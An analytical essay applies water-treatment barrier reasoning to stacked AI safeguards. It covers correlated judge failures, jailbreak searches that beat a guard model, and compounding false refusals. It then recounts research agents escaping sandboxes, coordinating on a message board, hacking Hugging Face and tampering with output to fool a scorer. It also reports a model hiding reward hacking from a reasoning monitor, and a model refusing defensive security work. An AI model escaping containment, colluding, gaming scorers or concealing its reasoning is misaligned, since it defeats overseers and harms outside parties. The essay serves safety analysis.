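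Yang's test was also flawed because an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5. In 36 of those, only a field in the log showed the change. The main pattern was the same for both versions, but the version mattered more elsewhere. One version of Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions and a newer one missed 95, though the newer one also raised far fewer false alarms. Logging and checking which version answered is an easy form of operational monitoring. A developer who doesn't do this could lose much of a barrier's effect without knowing it.

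### Seven safeguards under attack

The other study tested safeguards against prompts designed to get past them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out that "failing together" is ambiguous when an attacker can change the prompt. An attacker might get the same harmful answer past either of two safeguards but need a different prompt for each. Both safeguards would then be vulnerable to the same behaviour, though not to the same prompt. Alternatively, one prompt might get past both. Counting the behaviours or prompts to which both safeguards are vulnerable can't establish how often an attacker succeeds against the whole stack at once, which is what a developer most needs to know.

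Alotaibi and Ahmed tested all three on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small open models from 2023, with 100 harmful requests. They used an automated search to look for prompts that would make the model comply, and repeated each search three times. The results below are for Vicuna unless stated otherwise.

The seven safeguards were:

- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe
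- two filters that look for unusual text
- two probes that read the protected model's internal signals
- an instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a method that runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the answers

For harmful behaviours, the correlations between pairs of safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations don't necessarily indicate a serious shared weakness, because some harmful answers are easier to get out of the model than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeatedly attacked the model with no safeguard present, the results had an average correlation of 0.620 with one another. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is small compared with the differences of up to 0.094 among the three estimates behind it.

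The researchers then controlled for how easily the unprotected model gave each answer. This removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. The remaining correlation was too small and uncertain to show that any two mechanisms shared a blind spot.

The baseline matters because every test of a safeguard also tested the model's own safety training. Suppose engineers compared two useless water filters but measured each one only after chlorination. Both filters would appear to stop bacteria and miss *Cryptosporidium*, and their results would match closely, although only the chlorine had killed the bacteria. A correlation between AI safeguards can mislead in the same way unless researchers also test the model without the safeguards.

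The team ran the same 800 attack prompts through each of the seven safeguards. The guard model blocked 786, but two safeguards blocked none and two others blocked 7 and 30. These four were almost perfectly correlated because they blocked almost none of the prompts.

### What got past the assembled stack

The results for the whole stack show how much depended on the guard model. The right-hand column covers harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

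| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Reduction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | none | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 1.4-log | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 0.1-log | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 1.5-log | 83% |

This stack would do badly on the National Research Council's test of removing the strongest barrier. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards provide only 0.1-log of protection but still refuse almost as many harmless requests as the full stack. A developer could say the system has seven layers of protection, even though one layer provides nearly all of it.

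Alotaibi and Ahmed also checked whether results for single safeguards predict the result for the stack. They counted the requests on which the attack had beaten each of the six weaker safeguards separately. This count predicted a success rate of 47%, but the actual rate was 57%. On Llama-2, which refuses much more readily, the same method predicted 1.3%, and the actual rate was 6.3%.

The researchers attribute the difference to interactions between the safeguards, but chance probably explains much of it. By the correlation formula, two separate attacks on the unprotected model, each succeeding 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. The drop from 74% to 67% would look like protection, even though the model has none. For three of the four pairs that the researchers assembled, the predicted rates were between 65% and 67%, and the actual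 rates were between 72% and 76%. Combining the results of separate attacks counts chance failures as protection, which is a good reason to attack the whole stack directly.

### A reading that changed between versions

Yang compares the judges' correlations with those in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. In that version, all fifteen measurable pairs had positive correlations, from 0.30 to 0.75, and the study concluded that safeguards fail on overlapping inputs. The current version withdraws that wording because the attack had used different prompts against each safeguard. It also adds the baseline of 0.620, which makes the correlations much less remarkable.

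Yang says that the correlations between the judges' failures are about as large as those in the earlier study. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because Yang measured failures on identical actions, while the earlier study measured failures on the same behaviours. Yang's main result doesn't depend on the comparison.

The result for the assembled stack changed even more. In the earlier version, the single-safeguard results predicted that 19% of attacks would get past the six weaker safeguards, but the direct attack never succeeded. The stack therefore appeared safer than its parts suggested, whereas in the current version it appears less safe. The newer attack searches harder, and the researchers set at least one filter more loosely, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The later result supports the earlier team's warning that failing to find a successful prompt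 in one search did not prove that none existed.

### The guard model under a second attack

The guard model cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then used a second attack, in which a language model wrote the prompts and made about a thirtieth as many attempts. This attack was weaker than the first against every other safeguard, but 19% of its attempts got past the guard.

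The second attack succeeded 22% of the time against the unprotected model and 19% of the time with the guard in place, a reduction of less than 0.1-log. The comparison is rough because these figures come from separate searches. Even so, a validation study that used only the first attack would have given the guard a 1.4-log credit, nearly all of which would have been wrong for the second attack.

One of the text filters had the same problem to a greater degree, blocking every prompt from one type of attack and none from another. Chlorine is similarly selective, working well against bacteria but poorly against *Cryptosporidium*. However, a water supplier can list the organisms likely to be in a river, while an AI developer can't predict every kind of prompt that somebody might invent.

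### How false refusals compound

Each safeguard in a stack can block a request alone, so a harmless request gets an answer only if every safeguard lets it through. If the safeguards make their mistakes independently, the combined rate of false refusals is:

combined rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

where each f is one safeguard's own rate. Overlap, which is bad for catching attacks, is useful here. If two safeguards refuse the same harmless requests, the second adds no new mistakes.

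Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards tended to miss the same requests. If their mistakes had been independent, at least one safeguard would have refused 81% of the requests, but the actual figure was only 60%. When stacked together, the safeguards still refused 83% of the 100 requests, including 23 that none of them had refused on its own.

This is probably because some safeguards change the input that others receive. One adds an instruction to be careful, and another alters the prompt and combines several answers. Together they can make the model refuse a request that it would answer with either one alone. With the stack in place, the model answered only two of another 400 harmless requests, taken from a benchmark that measures excessive refusal. Llama-2 with the stack answered none of the 500 harmless requests in the two sets.

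Many of the requests in this experiment closely resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would not see 83% of their requests refused. Cunningham and colleagues' final classifier refused about 0.05% of real traffic. The experiment still shows that measuring each safeguard's false refusals separately can give the wrong total, even when the measurements are correct. A water plant with several automatic shut-offs also risks stopping too often, but unlike an AI service that has refused a harmless question, it can usually supply customers from storage while staff investigate.

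### Why judges from different companies make the same mistakes

Yang's result for vendors fits a wider pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time; random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models become more accurate, they may therefore miss fewer cases but also become less useful as checks on one another.

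Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of judges gains from its size. Nine models from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences relate logically, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The calculation uses k, the number of judges, and r, the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

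Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same problem among newer and stronger models. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each chose the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had little correlation with those of much weaker open models. Adding five open models to a group of six leading ones doubled the group's effective size, from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. On one set of questions, though, three leading models alone voted more accurately than the mixed group, so,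 as with Yang's rules, an independent judge has to be reasonably competent to be worth adding.

Safeguards in a series need only one correct alarm, not a majority, and the difference can be large. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

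In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong together on 51 in 1,000 questions, which is the closest figure there to a joint miss rate. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one in 1,000. By Yang's measure, the nine judges together are equivalent to about 2.6 independent layers.

Some of this overlap comes from cases that are hard for everyone, but estimates of how much vary widely. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main figure is 71%, Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%, and Kohli's main estimate is 7%. The studies define difficulty differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement:

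- Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how easily the unprotected model gave each harmful answer.
- Yang counted how many other safeguards got the case wrong.
- Kohli used disagreement among people, and a question that people find easy can still fool nearly every model.

Ghanem gives reasons to expect even different companies' models to make the same mistakes. The companies train their models on much of the same public text, test them against similar benchmarks and sometimes start from the same base model. A fixed rule or a mathematical proof doesn't share those weaknesses, but it covers only what its author thought to specify. This matches the strengths and weaknesses of the rule layer in Yang's study.

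Ghanem also describes two recent repetitions of Knight and Leveson's software experiment using programs written by AI. In one, 48 programs from 23 models often failed on the same inputs, especially where the instructions were hard or ambiguous. Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, combining five programs gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

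### Attackers look for what safeguards share

The most serious objection to applying the water industry's methods to AI is that an attacker, unlike a pathogen, can search for the cases that every safeguard misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed make a version of this objection themselves, arguing that reliability models for redundant parts assume a fixed mix of demands, whereas an attacker chooses the demands after seeing what the safeguards have in common.

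In the storm calculation, someone who could choose when to contaminate the river would choose a storm, when 3.28% of pathogens get past both barriers, about twenty times the yearly average. Similarly, an attacker who learned that Yang's rules barely cover cloud services would concentrate on those, leaving the judge to catch most of the attacks alone. If several judges have the same weakness, a single trick may get past them all. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that researchers have already published an attack that defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

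An AI safeguard's log reduction is not a stable property, since the guard model's figure fell from 1.4-log to less than 0.1-log when the attack changed. Any joint miss rate for deliberate misuse should therefore come with a description of the attack used to measure it, and developers should assume that a more skilled attacker will get more past the safeguards.

The objection is much weaker for accidents, because an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake is not searching for a gap between the rules and the judge. For such hazards, tests on a fixed set of cases are reasonably close to a water plant's records, provided the cases resemble real use. Models that misbehave fall somewhere in between, since only some may be capable enough to learn how their monitors work and avoid them.

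The removal test and daily checks on each safeguard also don't require the hazard to be predictable. An attacker who gets past the strongest safeguard has in effect removed it, so a developer has good reason to run the removal test before that happens.

Using different mechanisms should help too, because a single prompt must then pass several unrelated checks, but the evidence is mixed. The search in Alotaibi and Ahmed's earlier version never found a prompt that got past all six weaker safeguards, while the newer search succeeded more than half the time. Different mechanisms may have made attacks harder without reliably preventing them. Yang's combination of fixed rules and a judge looks more promising, but it has been tested only on a fixed set of cases, and Yang's list of remaining tests includes an attacker who adapts to both safeguards.

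## Reports from deployed AI systems: which safeguards failed together

Experiments on stacked safeguards assume that every safeguard is switched on and that somebody acts when one raises an alarm. AI companies' accounts of their own incidents include cases where a safeguard was off and nobody acted on an alarm. One account is detailed enough for readers to trace the hazard from barrier to barrier, as the Walkerton Inquiry did.

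### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents in separate sandboxes, could exploit software weaknesses. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of solving their tasks. Some got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, so the failure happened inside the company rather than in a product.

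In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it deliberately ran the agents without several safeguards. It left runtime filters off because they would have blocked the attacks it wanted to measure. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. Isolation was then the main barrier, much as chlorine was the only barrier left at Walkerton's Well 5.

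Agents could not reach the internet directly, but many needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal service. Agents exploited flaws in the service to get out of their sandboxes. They also used it to leave messages for agents in other sandboxes. The service was therefore a common cause of failure for two barriers, the isolation from the internet and the separation between sandboxes.

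OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spend a total of six days on its premises studying the agents' behaviour. They wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

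A made-up example shows how much difference a message board can make. Suppose 1,200 agents face two independent barriers, and each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way past each barrier. An agent working alone has to beat both, so the chance that any of the 1,200 succeeds is only about 0.12%. If the agents share their discoveries, one can beat the first barrier and another the second:

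chance that somebody beats a given barrier = 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

chance that the group beats both = 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 49%

Independent barriers are not enough here, because one attempt can build on another. OpenAI recommends several independent controls on the grounds that a group of agents would have to get past all of them "simultaneously", but in July the agents got past them one at a time over several days, leaving notes for one another.

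### Why so many agents tried

Some of the pressure on the barriers came from the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

OpenAI also found that models had sometimes earned rewards in training for copying hidden answers or getting around the limits of their environment, and that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. That model had also been in training while an earlier version of the message board was open. The first containment failure probably taught it habits that made the second more likely. Water suppliers don't face this kind of cascading failure, because a leaking pipe doesn't make bacteria better at getting through other barriers.

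Greenblatt also reports that the agents mistakenly worried that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. This worry helped cause the break-in, because the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

### Five warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
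|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning led responders to the evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the package service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
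| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping the evaluation that day and connected it to Hugging Face the next |

The monitoring was imperfect, but the response was worse. On 5 July the responders treated the problem as a software flaw, which they fixed and reported to the vendor within a day. They did not address the agents' behaviour, and on 8 July agents were back on the internet through a different flaw in the same service. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. In Walkerton, too, someone had the crucial information days before it reached the people who could have acted on it.

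The successful alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but responders only began stopping the active runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If the response had been slower, OpenAI might have been unable to trust its alerts as well.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they must pause the activity. The second rule matters more because it makes stopping the default, whereas on 27 June staff could let the run continue without showing that it was safe. An hour is still long compared with the 15 minutes California assumes for detecting a treatment failure, but OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

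### What the missing safeguards might have done

Like the Walkerton Inquiry, OpenAI estimated what each missing measure would have changed. It says its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and supporting software from its products reduced the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by up to a factor of 100 (2-log). The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

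These estimates are plausible but probably optimistic, because OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for and because the alerts of 27 June and 5 July reached staff without stopping the agents. The estimates also can't simply be combined, since the agents that ignore their instructions might be the same ones that get past the reviewer.

The reliability of the records also matters. Greenblatt reports that over 7% of about 1,300 transcripts contained deliberately false output from a command, although all the examples the outside investigators saw were easy-to-notice tests. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means the editing of finished logs, which the investigators never saw succeed either.

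Another company's safeguards hindered the defence. Hugging Face first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, but they "refused a large part of that work", as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Much of the work of analysing an attack looks like preparing one, so a filter that blocks attackers may also block the people responding to them. False refusals that are ordinarily a nuisance can weaken the response barrier in an emergency. A developer could reduce this risk by approving security teams before they need help.

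### How a penalty hid Gemini's shortcuts

OpenAI's plan relies heavily on monitoring models' chains of thought, but another safeguard can weaken that monitoring. Google gave an example in its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended.

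Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to mention them less.

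Consider a monitor that catches every shortcut the model mentions and no others. Its miss rate would have risen from 11.2% to 36.4%, reducing its protection from about 0.95-log to 0.44-log. If the signs of hacking tracked the true number of shortcuts, there were also 26% more to catch, so the number missed would have risen about fourfold:

1.26 × 36.4% ÷ 11.2% ≈ 4.1

Meanwhile, the number caught would have fallen by about a tenth. A developer who watched only the monitor's alerts would have concluded that the model was improving. Similarly, a treatment step that cleared the water without removing the parasites would take away the turbidity reading that might have given a warning.

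These figures come from one small run and one comparison, so a larger model might respond differently. But the mechanism is simple and could operate wherever developers train against the signal their monitor uses. OpenAI plans to have reward models discourage misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning. If those reward models score the written reasoning, they could weaken the monitoring that OpenAI is also expanding. Google avoids this problem by not penalising written reasoning, which leaves some bad reasoning uncorrected but keeps it visible.

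Developers may also not know how easily a model can disguise its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### Routes around a safeguard

Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for its contractors, and other safeguards may also cover one route to a model but not another. Many people use a chatbot through its website, while other companies build products that connect directly to the model through a developer interface. The difference between these two routes was central to a dispute over the 2026 US midterm elections.

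Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, described a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good that tested seven AI products with questions taken from popular Google searches. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to make a mistake such as missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT.

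In November 2026, NPR reported in "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters" that Anthropic said a nonprofit's test results might be partly
explained by the use of its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website.

Anthropic told Fortune (2024) that it was preparing a way to give users accurate voting information because it didn't train its model often enough to keep up with specific elections. This explanation makes technical sense. Such a safeguard makes up for old training data, so users can get outdated information wherever the safeguard is missing.

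But the interface is unlikely to explain the whole difference between Claude and ChatGPT. Suppose half of Claude's answers came through the developer interface and only one in ten of the website answers was wrong. About 57% of the developer interface answers would then have to be wrong to bring the average up to a third. If the nonprofit is right about the website, the safeguard was either inactive there too or did little good. Asking the same questions through both routes on the same day, with the safeguard on and off, would distinguish these possibilities.

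Companies have made similar objections before. Meta called the findings of a 2024 test "meaningless" because the testers hadn't used its model the way an ordinary person would. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that has run its own election tests, agrees that developer interfaces don't allow fully realistic research, and asks companies to give researchers better access. The objection is reasonable for tests of what the website tells voters. It doesn't apply to apps built on the unprotected route, and people may not know which route their app uses.

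Anthropic's election reports measured a different hazard, misuse. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules. That is about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or double that figure. After the election, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) again described misuse as rare. Both findings could be correct while a third of the answers about voting were wrong, because a voter who gets the wrong date hasn't misused anything. Similarly, Milwaukee's clean coliform tests were accurate but couldn't detect Cryptosporidium.

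Other testers also found errors across the industry. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% could have seriously misled a voter. This is about twice the rate Gardner gives for misleading answers about voting, but the two studies used different questions and definitions.

### A model that OpenAI held back

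Incident reports mostly cover barriers that failed, but one held in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters article "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

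The tests caught the problem, as a final inspection should, and OpenAI accepted a commercial cost to act on the results. But the earlier barriers, including safety training, had failed to stop it, and outsiders can't tell from one success how often the tests miss problems.

Holding back a release also protects only against hazards that begin with release. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had never been a candidate for release, so withholding it would have changed nothing. For such models, the barrier would have to come earlier, when a company first gives a model tools or network access. OpenAI now intends to run alignment tests on internal models as well.

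### Telling people and withdrawing a model

A boil-water notice goes to everyone who might drink the water, with instructions on what to do, while the rules for AI incidents mostly cover reporting to officials. The table compares the US drinking water rule with the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, and the law on advanced AI models that California passed that September.

| Rule | Event | Who must hear of it | Deadline after discovery |
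|---|---|---|---|
| US drinking water rule | An immediate health risk, such as *E. coli* in the supply | Customers | 24 hours |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach involving a model | The EU's AI Office | 5 days |
| EU code | A death involving a model | The EU's AI Office | 10 days |
| California's AI law | A "critical safety incident" | The state's emergency services office | 15 days |
| California's AI law | Such an incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

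Once OpenAI understood what had happened in July, it acted faster than most of these deadlines require. It informed Hugging Face on 20 July, a day after the alert, and the public on 21 July. But the agents had first broken into Hugging Face on 11 July, nine days before the warning, and Walkerton's residents waited about as long for advice to boil their water. Deadlines that start at discovery don't make discovery happen sooner. Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not known its agents were responsible.

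A notice is most useful to people who can act on it. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and had already replaced some, and the maker of the package service could repair its software. Someone who learns that a chatbot has become more deceptive has fewer options. For problems like that, the developer has to withdraw the model, much as a water utility would close a well rather than tell people to boil their water.

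OpenAI took days to fully withdraw its research models, even though it held every copy. By 23 July, it had reported that all work with the model family was shut down. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it found another saved version still in use and shut that down too. A developer that had published the weights could not have completed the withdrawal, because other people could have kept copies.

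On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, before those powers took effect.

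The law also may not apply. The Next Web reported in October, in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports", that some lawyers think a research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU's rules could miss an incident like this one entirely, because the model was never for sale. It would be odd to regulate a waterworks only after the water leaves the plant, because an accident inside could contaminate a neighbour's well.

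### What company reports leave out

Nearly everything known about these failures comes from the companies responsible for them. OpenAI's account includes embarrassing details, such as the decision not to stop the run on 27 June, which makes it more believable. But OpenAI decided what outsiders could examine. The METR investigation covered seven days and did not examine whether the safeguards worked, which is the main question in comparing them to water barriers. Greenblatt says the team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

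One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. METR's proposal is less strict, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

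These reports cover only incidents that somebody noticed. Like outbreak surveys, they leave out the days when one barrier failed and another held. OpenAI has begun searching millions of past runs for some of the missing cases. It found that models had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during earlier training, a pattern nobody had recognised at the time.

Developers could estimate how many failures remain unnoticed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two separate checks search the same set of logs, and the developer compares what they find:

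estimated total = (found by first check × found by second check) ÷ found by both

If a monitor finds 40 incidents, human reviewers find 25, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100. The two checks together found 55 different incidents, so both missed about 45. This calculation also assumes that the checks are independent. If both tend to find the same obvious cases, more incidents will appear on both lists and the estimate will be too low. A developer that used two similar language models as its checks could badly underestimate how many incidents both had missed.
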